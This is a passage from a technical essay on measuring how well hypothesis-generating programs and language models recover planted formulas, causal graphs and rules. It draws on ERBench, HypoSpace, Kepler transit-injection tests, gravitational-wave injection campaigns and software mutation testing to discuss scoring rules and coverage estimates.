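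No program can apply such a rule correctly to every pair of formulas. Two formulas are equal if their difference is zero everywhere, and Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide this for all expressions built from common functions such as sine, the exponential and the absolute value. Because sin(πx) is zero only when x is a whole number, sines can be used to write an expression that is zero everywhere only if a certain equation has no whole-number solutions. No algorithm can decide for every equation whether such solutions exist. Simpler languages can avoid the problem. With polynomials, for example, multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms always gives the answer.

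In practice, testers either trust computer algebra or compare the formulas' values. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tried both while building ERBench:

| | Computer algebra | Numerical check |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Simplify the difference and the ratio | Compute the difference and the ratio at 1,000 random points |
| Possible error | Rejects equal formulas that it can't simplify | Accepts different formulas with almost the same values |
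| Effect on the recovery rate | Too low | Too high |
| Average time per check | 2.55 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

They made an equivalent and a non-equivalent version of each Feynman equation. They chose the faster of the two methods because both classified every pair correctly. But the test was easy, because SymPy itself had rearranged the formulas to make the equivalent versions and so was likely to recognise them. The non-equivalent versions replaced x with x + 1, which usually changes the values a lot.

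Generators write formulas in forms that are harder to match. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, by Viktor Martinek, lists pairs that the SymPy rule failed to match. In one, the planted formula was 0.39894 × exp(−v²/2) and the alternative was 0.39894 × 0.60653^(v²). The two are the same apart from rounding, because 0.60653 is e^(−1/2) to five digits.

Numerical checks with a strict tolerance can reject the right formula, because a generator that fits constants to noisy data will get them slightly wrong. The tester can instead check whether some choice of constants would make the proposed form match the planted formula. This favors forms with extra terms, since ax² + bx + c can reproduce x² + x by setting c to zero. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) reports a "sufficiency" rate alongside the recovery rate and uses the difference between them to measure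 the remaining redundancy of this kind.

### Lists of accepted forms

Martinek's solution is to keep a list of accepted forms for each planted formula. A form qualifies if it is algebraically equivalent to the original and has at most 20% more operators and operands. About every 15 seconds, the software rounds the constants in the generator's best formulas so far, compares them with the list, and stops the search if one matches. It saves promising formulas that don't match, and a person later checks them for new equivalent forms. Any that qualify go on the list and count retroactively as recoveries.

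Martinek tested this on SRSD, the version of the Feynman database with realistic ranges. SymbolicRegression.jl, the search engine behind PySR, recovered 44.7% of the formulas, up from 26.7% in an earlier study that used the SRBench rule. On the hardest group of problems, its recovery rate rose from 4% to 17.4%. Early stopping cut computing time by 41.2%.

The new scoring explains only part of this increase, and nobody knows how large a part. Martinek also limited the generator's formulas to one and a half times the size of each problem's planted formula, while the earlier study used one fixed limit. The new limit makes the search easier and gives the generator a clue about the answer. To isolate the effect of scoring, a tester would have to score the same proposals under both scoring rules.

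With early stopping, a formula also counts as recovered if it was among the best at some point in the search, even if the generator would have dropped it later. Martinek argues that this is harmless without noise, because only an equally acceptable formula should displace a perfect one. On noisy data, an overfitted formula could displace the planted one, so the tester should let the search finish and check the final list. The 20% limit on length is also optional. A longer version of the planted formula makes the same predictions, so for coverage the limit matters only if the later evaluation penalises length.

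### ERBench

ERBench (June 2026) is the largest recovery test for equations in this literature. Its public set has 10,000 formulas for developers to practise on. Of these, 5,303 are randomly generated, 3,757 describe integer sequences, and 940 come from earlier benchmarks, Wikipedia, probability theory and physics problems. To vary the random formulas, Kahlmeyer and colleagues generated equal numbers for every combination of 4 to 15 operations and one to three variables, and left out any that a straight-line fit could almost reproduce.

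The scores come from a separate set of 1,000 secret formulas. Developers download data from these formulas, run their own programs and submit one formula for each problem. To stop anyone from working out the answers through repeated attempts, the website draws new data for each request and shuffles the problems, rows and input variables. Developers therefore can't easily match problems between downloads. The website uses a request number to reconstruct the shuffling when the answers come in, accepts each number once and returns only average scores.

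Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran five programs with default settings, plus ordinary linear regression as a baseline. In the table, subexpression overlap (higher is better) and edit distance (lower is better) measure partial success.

| Method | Recovery rate | Subexpression overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySR (evolves formulas) | 0.29 | 0.49 | 13.4 |
| gplearn (evolves formulas) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 45.2 |
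| DSR (neural network trained on each problem) | 0.00 | 0.28 | 17.6 |
| E2E (pretrained neural network) | 0.00 | 0.17 | 30.4 |
| Operon (evolves formulas) | 0.00 | 0.13 | 37.0 |
| Linear regression | 0.00 | 0.25 | 14.6 |

PySR recovered nearly all of the 40 physics equations in the earlier comparison but only 29% here, which shows how much a recovery rate depends on the planted formulas. The difference seems to come mainly from formula size. On the Feynman equations, PySR recovered almost all formulas with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. Noise lowered its recovery rate and more data raised it, but both had less effect than size.

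Developers submit one formula per problem, so ERBench measures how well a system selects from its candidates. PySR's list of candidates may have contained planted formulas that were not submitted, so 29% is a lower bound on the share it proposed. It is also hard to estimate from this figure what share of another set of formulas PySR would recover, because ERBench does not disclose how it generates its secret formulas. A tester could make that estimate if ERBench published recovery rates by size and type of formula. ERBench also does not fix the computing budget. The website records how long each developer takes to submit, but a developer with faster machines can do more searching in the same time.

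### Partial credit

The subexpression overlap in the table is the Jaccard index. The tester lists every distinct piece of each formula, from single variables up to the whole expression, and divides the number of pieces the formulas share by the number of distinct pieces across both. If the planted formula is (x + y) × z and the proposal is (x + y) + z, they share x, y, z and x + y. They differ only in the whole expression, which adds one unshared piece for each formula, so the overlap is 4/6, or about 0.67.

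Linear regression scored 0.25 without recovering anything, almost as high as DSR's 0.28. For example, suppose the planted formula is sin(x × y), whose pieces are x, y, x × y and the whole formula. The sum x + y shares two pieces with it, out of five distinct pieces across both formulas, for an overlap of 0.40. A longer proposal, exp(x) × cos(x × y) + y × y, shares three pieces because it correctly includes x × y, but its five wrong pieces bring the total to nine and the overlap down to 0.33. The sum scores higher because it has only one wrong piece.

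Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one expression tree into the other, has the same weakness. On that measure, linear regression beat every program except PySR.

PySR's average overlap of 0.49 with the planted formulas includes the 29% of problems it solved. If each of those scored 1, its wrong answers averaged only about 0.28, roughly the same as DSR and linear regression. Kahlmeyer and colleagues instead conclude from the 0.49 average that even PySR's wrong answers share about half their pieces with the planted formulas.

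Partial credit can help developers find where a search goes wrong, but it shouldn't count towards the recovery rate, because a later step that ranks complete hypotheses can't repair a half-correct one.

### Causal graphs

For causal graphs, the right scoring rule depends on the data and on how the graph will be used. If the tester plants X → Y → Z, one option is to accept any graph in its equivalence class, which also contains X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z.

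Another option is to count the missing, extra and reversed arrows, as in the earlier comparison of causal discovery algorithms. This count is called the structural Hamming distance.

Structural intervention distance measures how well the graph predicts the effects of actions. Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann introduced it in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013). It works like this:

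1. Take an ordered pair of variables and ask how forcing the first to a new value would affect the second.
2. Answer from observational data, holding constant whatever the proposed graph shows as the direct causes of the first variable. If the graph shows the second variable as one of those causes, answer that there is no effect.
3. Check the answer against the true graph.
4. Repeat for every ordered pair and count the wrong answers.

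Three variables give six ordered pairs, so the worst possible score is 6. Here is how four proposals compare when the planted graph is X → Y → Z:

| Proposed graph | Same equivalence class | Hamming distance | Intervention distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z, plus X → Z | No | 1 | 0 |
| X ← Y → Z | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| X ← Y ← Z | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| No arrows | No | 2 | 3 |

The graph with an extra arrow fails the equivalence test but correctly predicts the effect of every intervention, because the extra arrow's strength is estimated from the data as zero. *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) gives a similar example. The fully reversed chain passes the equivalence test, but its predictions are wrong for every intervention.

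The empty graph does better than the reversed chain because the measure uses a graph only to decide what to hold constant. The empty graph gives it nothing to hold constant, so every correlation counts as an effect. That is correct for the effects of X on Y, X on Z and Y on Z, but wrong for the three effects in the other direction.

The intervention distance is the most relevant of these measures for a guardrail, but a generator can exploit it. A generator that gets the causal order right can score zero by drawing every arrow the order allows. With ten variables, that means 45 arrows, most of which may be unnecessary. A tester who counts a distance of zero as a recovery should therefore also limit the number of extra arrows.

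Accepting any graph in the equivalence class is reasonable when the generator had only observational data, but the guardrail must then account for every graph in the class. If the generator proposes only X ← Y ← Z, the tester counts it as a recovery, but a guardrail using that graph would treat changes to X as harmless to Z. The system should add the other members of the class to the list before anyone uses the list.

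The tester can also check predictions directly instead of comparing graphs. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) describes measures that compare a model's predictions with data from interventions that weren't in its training data. These measures don't need a known graph, so they also work on real experiments. In a planted test, the simulator can easily produce the intervention data.

### Hypotheses in words

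Hypotheses in sentences are harder to score because people can express the same idea in many ways. Take the earlier example of customers who become six percentage points more likely to leave once their last purchase was more than 47 days ago, and suppose the generator returns three proposals:

- Customers who haven't bought anything for seven weeks are about six points more likely to leave.
- Customers who lose interest tend to leave.
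- Customers who stop opening emails are more likely to leave.

Reference matching compares each proposal with the planted text or with its parts, such as the variable, the cut-off and the size of the effect. Comparing the wording would reject the first proposal even though it is nearly right. Comparing the parts works better if the tester accepts numbers that are close, but it can't show whether a proposal that matches nothing is false.

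A language model judge would probably accept the first proposal, because it can recognise that seven weeks is about 47 days. It might also accept the second, which sounds similar but is too vague to test. The chance of a false recovery grows with the number of proposals. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect proposals and the generator makes 25, about 22% of the planted hypotheses that the generator missed will count as recoveries. The tester should have people check a sample of the accepted matches and measure the judge's error rate at the proposal budget used in the test.

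A simulated intervention checks whether a claim is true. For the third proposal, the tester changes whether the simulated customers open their emails and sees whether more of them leave. If no more leave, the claim is false, even if the two are strongly correlated in the data. If more do leave, the claim is true but describes a different mechanism from the planted one, so interventions alone can't establish recovery.

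The methods work best together, as in OpenHypBench, where the judge makes only the final match. There, a true claim that matches no planted mechanism raises a method's precision but not its recall. This is the right way to score coverage, because a generator shouldn't lose credit for an unexpected true claim, but its list is still missing the planted mechanism.

### When the planted rule is not the best answer

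Sometimes the generator proposes a hypothesis that fits the data better than the planted one. Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, gave eleven language models 600 logic puzzles about small worlds of 9 to 12 objects. Each puzzle has a default rule, such as "anything linked to a red object is round", that some objects break. The model has to write a single rule that identifies the exceptions in several worlds, and it should mark as few objects as possible.

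Batzoglou built many of the puzzles by planting an exception rule and generating worlds where it works. He calls the planted rule a "generator artifact" and doesn't treat it as the only correct answer. A solver, a program that checks logical statements exactly, tests whether each proposed rule works and counts the exceptions, so scoring doesn't require a judge or a match with the planted rule.

The models often marked fewer exceptions than the planted rule did. In two of the three types of puzzle, GPT-5.4 did so in 56.8% of its valid answers. For one of the seven default rules, nine of the eleven models marked fewer exceptions on average than the planted rule. A test that accepted only the planted rule would have counted all of these answers as failures.

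However, many of GPT-5.4's rules seem to have been patchworks that fitted only the worlds in the puzzle. Its formulas that beat the planted rule averaged 90 symbols, while the valid formulas from Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 15. Batzoglou then tested each model's rules on five new worlds per puzzle. The share of puzzles in which the rule worked fell from 85% to 25% for GPT-5.4, from 99% to 62% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 95% to 82% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The new worlds weren't harder, since Batzoglou had chosen some of the original worlds specifically to defeat simple wrong rules and didn't do this for the new ones.

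A tester can use the same check whenever a rival fits as well as the planted hypothesis. New data generated from the planted hypothesis, preferably over a wider range or with new interventions, will often show whether the rival fits only the first dataset. If the rival fails on the new data, the tester should count a miss, although the recovery ceiling may show that the original data made the miss hard to avoid. If the rival still fits, the two hypotheses may be equivalent. The tester should then try to prove that they are, add the rival to the accepted forms, and rescore every generator against the longer list.

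## Estimating coverage of hypotheses nobody planted

A tester measures how well a generator recovers hypotheses that somebody already knows, but wants to learn how well it will find hypotheses that nobody knows yet. To connect the two, Kahlmeyer and colleagues argue that the most credible algorithm for discovering unknown laws is the one that most reliably recovers known laws.

This is sensible advice for choosing between programs. PySR recovered 29% of ERBench's secret formulas and Operon recovered none, so PySR is the better choice for a new problem. But that assumes the ranking will carry over to the new problem, and the ranking in the earlier comparison of causal discovery algorithms didn't carry over.

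The argument is weaker when used to estimate coverage. Someone who relies on a guardrail needs to know how often the true hypothesis will be missing from the list. PySR's 29% can be used to estimate this only if the new hypotheses are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Kahlmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of problems may favor some kinds of algorithm and may include too few equations from fields such as finance and economics.

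The tester can correct for a skewed mix of planted hypotheses by measuring the recovery rate in each stratum and weighting each rate by that stratum's share of the target population.

### Combining the strata

Let P(s) be the share of the target population in stratum s, and r(s) the generator's recovery rate in that stratum. Then

coverage = Σ P(s) × r(s)

Suppose a tester plants 400 formulas and sorts them by length:

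| Stratum | Planted | Recovered | Recovery rate | Share of planted formulas | Share of target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 280 | 266 | 0.95 | 70% | 20% |
| Medium | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 25% | 40% |
| Long | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 40% |

The generator recovered 317 of the 400 formulas, or 79%. Its estimated coverage is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 41%. The raw rate is almost twice as high because most of the planted formulas were short, and the generator is good at short formulas.

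The target shares come from the tester's judgement about where people will use the generator, and the calculation doesn't test them. In this example, moving one percentage point of target share from short formulas to long ones lowers coverage by 0.9 points. A tester who is unsure of the shares can report coverage for several plausible sets. If the tester also publishes the recovery rate for each stratum, readers who disagree with those sets can calculate coverage using their own.

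### How much a few planted hypotheses can tell

The long formulas make up 40% of the target population, but the tester planted only 20 of them. The generator recovered one, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 25% for its recovery rate on long formulas. At a true rate of 25%, it would recover one or none of the 20 about 2.4% of the time, so a much higher rate is hard to reconcile with the result. At a true rate of 0.13%, it would recover at least one about 2.5% of the time.

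The raw recovery rate hardly depends on where in this range the true rate lies, because long formulas are only 5% of the planted set. But coverage depends on it a lot, and could be anywhere from 39% to 49% if the other two rates are exactly right.

The tester could have estimated coverage more precisely by distributing the same 400 formulas differently. The standard error of the coverage estimate is smallest when the number planted in each stratum is proportional to P(s) × √[r(s) × (1 − r(s))]. Planting 53 short formulas, 242 medium ones and 105 long ones would therefore cut the standard error from 2.8 percentage points to 1.7. Medium formulas get the most because they make up a large share of the target population and the generator's success on them is the least predictable. A small trial run can supply rough values for the recovery rates, which the tester doesn't know in advance.

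These calculations assume that the tester draws the planted hypotheses independently, which isn't always true. NewtonBench, for example, uses each altered law in three tasks. A generator that can't find a law in one task may well fail in the other two, so an interval that treats all the tasks as independent could be too narrow by a factor of up to about 1.7.

If the generator recovers nothing in a stratum, its true recovery rate there could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no recoveries in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. The limit is about 15% after 20 attempts without a recovery, and 1% after 300.

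The same rule applies to perfect scores, which matter more for safety. A generator that recovers all 20 planted hypotheses in a stratum may still miss about 14% of such hypotheses in actual use. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, the tester would need about 300 recoveries in a row.

If a tester plants no hypotheses in a stratum, the recovery rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the tester had planted no long formulas, they could have concluded only that coverage was between 39% and 79%.

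### Weighting individual hypotheses

Strata correct the mix coarsely. If the tester knows the probability g(h) that the sampler draws each hypothesis h, the tester can correct for each hypothesis separately. Each recovered hypothesis counts for its importance weight, w(h)/g(h), where w(h) is its weight in the target population. The coverage estimate is the sum of the importance weights of the recovered hypotheses, divided by the number planted.

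In the example, the weight is 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for a short formula, 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for a medium one and 0.4/0.05 = 8 for a long one. The recovered formulas have a total weight of 76 + 80 + 8 = 164, and dividing by 400 gives 41% again. The single long formula counts as much as 28 short ones, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the generator happened to find it.

The effective sample size measures how much the unequal weights reduce precision. *Accuracy Requirements for Empirically-Measured Selection Functions* (Farr, 2019) defines it as the squared estimate divided by the estimate's variance. It is about 184 in the example, and would have been about 278 if the tester had drawn all 400 formulas from the target population. The standard error is the estimate divided by the square root of the effective sample size, which gives 3.0 percentage points for the reweighted test and 2.5 for the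 direct one. A relative error of 10% requires an effective sample size of 100, and halving the error requires four times that size.

An estimate can be wrong even when its effective sample size is good, because that figure reflects only the hypotheses the tester drew. The earlier sampler, for example, draws a straight line only about once in 91,500 attempts. If straight lines make up 30% of the target population, each one has a weight of more than 27,000, but a typical planted set will contain none. The estimate will then count that entire 30% as missed, even if the generator can recover every straight line.

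A simple check for this is to average the weights of all the planted hypotheses, including the ones the generator missed. The average should be about 1. Without the straight lines, it would be about 0.7.

Importance weights also require the tester to know g(h). That is straightforward for a program that draws formulas from a grammar. But when a language model suggests the hypotheses, nobody knows how likely it was to suggest each one, so the tester has to use strata instead.

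### Planets planted in telescope data

Astronomers have used planted signals like this for years. The Kepler space telescope looked for planets around other stars by watching for transits, the slight dimming of a star when a planet passes in front of it. Its purpose was to find out how common Earth-sized planets are in orbits that might support life, so astronomers needed to know how many planets the search software had missed.

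*Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline I* (Christiansen, 2013) defines completeness as the share of discoverable planets that the search detects. As with the recovery ceiling, planets that the data could never reveal don't count as misses.

In *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020), Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues tested the version of the software that produced Kepler's final catalogue. They added the transits of one artificial planet to the images of each of 146,295 stars, then processed the images as usual. The software recovered 45,281 of the planets, or 31%.

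That rate says little about real planets, because the team had deliberately made many signals too weak to detect. They wanted to find the signal strength at which detection starts to fail. For strong signals, the software recovered 90% to 95% on average, with some variation between groups:

| Group | Recovery rate for strong signals |
|---|---|
| Shorter orbits, up to about 300 days | 95–96% |
| Longest orbits, up to 500 days | 87–91% |
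| Stars with little correlated noise | 97% |
| Stars with more correlated noise | 90% |
| Faintest stars | 81% |

(Correlated noise is random variation that lasts for hours or longer, for example because the star itself flickers.)

The drop at long periods affects the planets that the mission most wanted to count, those with orbits of about 365 days, like Earth's. Christiansen and colleagues therefore advise astronomers to measure completeness for the range of periods they care about instead of using the overall average. The team had also planted more long-period planets than a realistic mix would contain. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017) explains that these planets are hard to find and that planting extra ones made it possible to measure how often the software missed them.

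Some of the features that affected recovery weren't obvious beforehand. Simulating one planet per star gives only an average over many stars, so the team also ran a narrower test with about 600,000 artificial signals in each of roughly 100 stars. This helped them discover that correlated noise was important. They warn that they may have missed other features because the narrower tests covered relatively few stars. A tester of theory generators could likewise plant one hypothesis in each of many settings, then thousands in a few settings to look for features that the strata left out.

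Completeness also changed significantly from one version of the Kepler software to the next, so astronomers have to use the figure for the version that produced their catalogue. Developers update language models often, so a recovery rate measured on one version may be a poor guide to how later versions perform.

### Reweighted signals in gravitational-wave searches

Kepler's astronomers mostly reported completeness group by group, while researchers who search for gravitational waves use importance weights. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space, and the detectors pick up those from merging black holes and neutron stars. The researchers add simulated signals to the data to estimate how many mergers their searches miss.

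The volume of space in which a gravitational-wave search can detect black hole pairs depends on what kinds of black holes exist, because heavier pairs are easier to detect. Testing each theory about the population with its own simulated signals would take a lot of computing time. *Estimation of the Sensitive Volume for Gravitational-wave Source Populations* (Tiwari, 2017) showed that one general set of simulated signals could be used to test many theories.

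Tiwari compared reweighted estimates with direct ones for two theories about the masses of black holes. The quantity of interest was the amount of space and time in which the search could detect mergers, here in hundredths of a cubic gigaparsec-year:

| Theory of masses | Signals drawn from the theory | General signals, reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a logarithmic scale | 4.61 ± 0.10 | 4.54 ± 0.13 |
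| Power law | 1.38 ± 0.03 | 1.36 ± 0.06 |

The reweighted estimates were about 1.5% lower, well within the statistical error, although the error was twice as large for the power law. This is good evidence that reweighting works when the weights capture everything that differs between the two populations. Here only the masses differed, and physicists know exactly how the masses affect the signal. Nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a hypothesis hard for a language model to think of.

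The method also needs enough effective samples. Farr calculated that a population study needs more than four times as many as it has real detections. Below that, the detectable share is so uncertain that the calculation no longer gives a most probable merger rate. *GWTC-4.0* (2025), an analysis of the expansion of the universe, still applies this rule. A planted-hypothesis test has no catalogue of real detections, so the tester has to choose the sample size based on the precision required.

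*Compact Binary Coalescence Sensitivity Estimates with Injection Campaigns* (Essick, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) describes how large such a test can become. The researchers expected at most 612 real detections by the end of the detectors' fourth observing run, so the rule required an effective sample size of at least 2,448, and they aimed for 10,000 to be safe. Reweighting to a detailed theory can leave only about one effective sample per hundred recovered signals, so they planned for a million recoveries.

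For the first part of the run, they drew 433,157,717 signals and discarded those too weak for any search to find. They searched for the remaining 3,974,400 and recovered 476,415, which is 12% of the signals they searched for but only 0.11% of those they drew. The estimate for a population has to use the larger total, because real mergers can also be too weak to detect. Similarly, a tester could save computing time by not running the generator on datasets with a recovery ceiling near zero, but would still have to count those datasets as misses in the total.

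To choose which signals to draw, they started from a distribution similar to the known population and widened it to include unusual objects. They then used a fast approximation of the search to calculate the effective sample size for several theories of interest, and adjusted the distribution where that size was too low. *A neural network emulator* (2024) explains why they started close to the target. If the simulated signals come from a very different distribution, an accurate estimate requires a very large number of recoveries.

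Essick and colleagues also warn about gaps in the planted set. The simulated signals for the third observing run included no objects that were both lighter than two solar masses and spinning fast. The formula still gives a number for a population with many such objects, but that number leaves them out. They call this a "silent truncation error" because nothing in the output shows the omission.

### Bugs planted in software

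Software engineers face a version of this problem closer to the tester's, because they too want to know about things nobody has found. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed estimating the number of undiscovered faults in a program by planting artificial ones. Suppose an engineer plants 50 faults, and testing finds 40 of them (80%) along with 12 native faults, meaning ones already in the program. If testing also found 80% of the native faults, the program originally had 12/0.8 = 15 of them, and three are still there.

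Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. With 40 of 50 planted faults found, the true rate could be from 66% to 90%, which would mean about 13 to 18 native faults. A bigger problem arises if the native faults are harder to find than the planted ones. If testing catches only 40% of them, there were originally 30 and 18 remain. The engineer can't detect this by planting more faults.

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) checked whether artificial faults behave like real ones. They used 357 real faults from five Java programs totaling 321,000 lines of code. They also made about 230,000 mutants, which are copies of a program with one small automatic change, such as a different arithmetic sign or a deleted statement.

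For each real fault, they compared a set of tests with the same set plus one test that exposed the fault. If adding that test also caught more mutants, mutants could stand in for that kind of fault. This was true of 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger rules for making mutants, and the remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants.

Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the program's code each set ran. This supports using artificial faults to compare sets of tests, much as Kahlmeyer and colleagues use known equations to compare programs. It doesn't show that a set of tests that catches 80% of mutants will catch 80% of real faults, which Mills's estimate assumes.

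The real faults were also a selected group. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 corrections that developers had marked as bug fixes, and kept the 357 that they could reproduce with a test and separate from other changes. A fault that no developer had noticed could not be in the sample, so even this study has no data on the faults that are hardest to find. A collection of published scientific hypotheses has the same limitation.

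The estimate also depends on how the artificial faults are made. Andrews (2005) found that automatically generated mutants resembled real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. An engineer who planted faults by hand would overestimate how many real faults remained. Similarly, a tester who plants hypotheses that are unusually hard to find could underestimate a generator's coverage.

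### When the estimate is valid

The weighted estimate of coverage is correct, apart from chance error, if every stratum of the target population contains planted hypotheses and the generator recovers planted and unplanted hypotheses at the same average rate within each stratum.

A tester who could draw hypotheses at random from the target population would satisfy the first condition, and a large enough sample would satisfy the second. Random drawing is easy when a grammar defines the population. But if the population is meant to represent the hypotheses that will turn out to be true in a hospital or a laboratory, the tester can't draw from it at random, because nobody knows what those hypotheses are. The tester has to draw from a substitute population and argue that it is similar enough.

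Strata that are too broad can break the first condition. Suppose the medium formulas in the example have four to eight operators, and the generator recovers formulas with four much more often than formulas with eight. If most of the planted ones have four or five, the generator could recover 50% of them but an average of only 30% of the medium formulas in the target population. Coverage would then be 33% instead of 41%.

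The tester can look for such problems by splitting each stratum by another feature and comparing the recovery rates. If medium formulas with trigonometric functions are recovered much less often than other medium formulas, formulas with trigonometric functions should have their own stratum. The earlier comparison between authors can also reveal a difference in difficulty, even when the tester doesn't know its cause.

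But more strata mean fewer planted hypotheses in each. Five features with three levels apiece give 243 strata, and even 20 hypotheses per stratum would require 4,860. The Kepler team reduced this problem by fitting a smooth curve of recovery rate against signal strength, so that the estimate at each strength also used data from nearby strengths. A tester could fit a similar curve for formula length, but it would be reliable only over the planted lengths, and extending it to longer formulas would be a guess.

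Blind spots that the planter and the generator share also break the first condition and are probably the most worrying problem. Unknown true hypotheses may have remained unknown because they are strange to people and to the language models that learned from people. A stratum for unfamiliar hypotheses would help, but a tester can fill it only with hypotheses that someone can write down. The tester can check the estimate directly by seeing whether it predicts recovery on reserved families.

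The second condition is easier to check, because the tester can count the planted hypotheses in each stratum. The sampling guarantee from Panayiotou and colleagues does not replace this count.

### Hypotheses outside the planted language

Reweighting can't help with hypotheses that can't be written in the planted language. If the tester plants only formulas made from addition and multiplication, g(h) is zero for every formula that needs a logarithm. The importance weight would require dividing by zero, and there are no results to weight. Planting more formulas from the same language makes the estimate for that language more precise, but it doesn't measure how well the generator recovers formulas that need logarithms.

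The tester can at least put bounds on overall coverage. If a share u of the true hypotheses lies outside the language, and coverage inside it is c, overall coverage is between (1 − u) × c and (1 − u) × c + u. OpenHypBench, for example, excludes causal loops. If a fifth of the true mechanisms contained loops and coverage of the rest were 41%, overall coverage would be between 33% and 53%.

Sometimes the tester can narrow this range by looking at how the generator works. A program that outputs only graphs without loops can't propose a mechanism with a loop, so the answer is 33%. A language model can write about loops, but the tester doesn't know how often it would do so when needed.

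The other option is to extend the language. *The impact of selection biases on tests of general relativity* (2023) does this for gravitational waves. The standard set of 156,878 simulated black-hole signals follows Einstein's theory, so it can't show whether searches tend to miss signals that violate it. The paper adds random deviations from the theory to these signals and searches for them again. This measures the bias against deviations of the chosen forms, but both the search and the test could still miss a violation of some other form.

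Estimating the share u requires evidence from outside the test. One way would be to take the hypothesis language that researchers in a field would have written down twenty years ago and count the field's later discoveries that it can't express. The count would probably be too low, since it would leave out whatever the field still hasn't discovered.

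## Checking the estimate against complete lists and held-out families

A coverage estimate is a prediction about hypotheses that nobody planted, and a tester can check it directly in two ways. The first is to choose a space small enough for a program to list every hypothesis in it, then count how many the generator proposes. The second is to keep a family of hypotheses out of the generator's training data, estimate coverage without that family, and then plant it to see whether the estimate holds.

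Both checks are limited because complete lists exist only for spaces far smaller than those in real science, and a held-out family is still one that somebody thought of. But if an estimate fails even these checks, we have little reason to trust it on harder problems.

### HypoSpace

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gave language models puzzles with several right answers and asked for all of them. A program lists every answer beforehand, so admissible-set coverage needs no estimating. There are three types of puzzle:

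- **Causal graphs.** The model learns which variables change when an experimenter disturbs one of them. Suppose disturbing A changes B and C. Five graphs of three variables fit, because A can affect B and C separately, or reach one through the other, with or without a direct arrow as well. If disturbing B also changes C, only two graphs remain: A → B → C, and the same graph with an extra arrow from A to C.
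- **Stacks of blocks.** The model sees from above which squares hold blocks, but not how high the stacks are. Three occupied squares and a maximum height of three give 3³ = 27 arrangements.
- **Genetic rules.** The model sees whether offspring have a trait for some combinations of parents, and proposes rules such as "the mother has it and the father doesn't".

Chen and colleagues report three measures. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the data. Uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal. Recovery is their name for admissible-set coverage. They usually allowed a model exactly as many proposals as there were hypotheses on the list.

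The seven models date from May 2024 (GPT-4o) to August 2025 (GPT-5), so the scores may be too low for current models. Even so, the strongest ones were almost perfect on the original graph and block puzzles. With 27 block arrangements to find, GPT-5 covered 98.8% and Grok-4 covered 99.8%. Chen and colleagues therefore gave three of the models longer lists:

| Model | Coverage of 160 causal graphs | Coverage of 125 block arrangements |
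|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| Grok-4 | 57.7% | 79.2% |

Every proposal in these runs was valid, so the whole shortfall came from repeats. GPT-5 proposed about 114 different graphs, and its other 46 or so proposals were repeats of those.

### Is 71% a collapse?

Chen and colleagues call this "mode collapse", meaning that a model keeps returning to a few favourite answers. They explain it with a formula for expected coverage. Suppose the list has M hypotheses and the model makes N independent proposals, each of which is hypothesis h with probability p(h). Then

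expected admissible-set coverage = (1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))^N]

This resembles the formula for the sampling ceiling, except that it weights every hypothesis on the list equally instead of by its posterior. Coverage is low when the probabilities are very uneven. If ten of the 160 graphs share 90% of the probability and the other 150 share the rest, 160 proposals will cover about 16% of the list on average.

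Expected coverage is highest when all the hypotheses are equally likely. Even then, 160 independent proposals would cover on average only 1 − (159/160)^160, or about 63%, of 160 hypotheses. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered more than this on the graphs, which would be surprising if their proposals were independent. The shorter lists are stronger evidence against independence, because 27 independent proposals would cover on average at most 64% of 27 arrangements, and GPT-5 averaged 98.8%.

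The models must have seen their earlier proposals. Chen and colleagues describe the samples as independent in one place, but their procedure gives the model its history, and they later call the ordinary method "memory-based".

A generator with a memory should be compared with one that never repeats itself, which would cover 100% of the graphs. 71% falls short of that, but the formula for independent draws can't explain the shortfall, and "collapse" is a strong word for a model that found more than two thirds of the graphs. A model that can write and run code might avoid the problem, since a short program can list all 160 graphs without repeats.

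The formula does apply when the generator makes each proposal without seeing the earlier ones, as when a developer runs many copies of a model in parallel. Coverage could then be far below 63%. Testers should therefore state whether the generator sees its earlier proposals, and ideally test it both ways.

### The genetic rules that every model missed

On the genetic puzzles, none of the seven models using the ordinary method found any admissible rule with more than three operators (words such as "and", "or" and "not"). The published percentages fit one puzzle with 78 admissible rules, 49 simple and 29 complex. GPT-5 would then have found 30 of the simple rules and none of the complex ones.

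This looks like the kind of gap that a planted test could miss. A tester who planted only simple rules would have estimated GPT-5's coverage at 61%, but it covered 38% of the full list.

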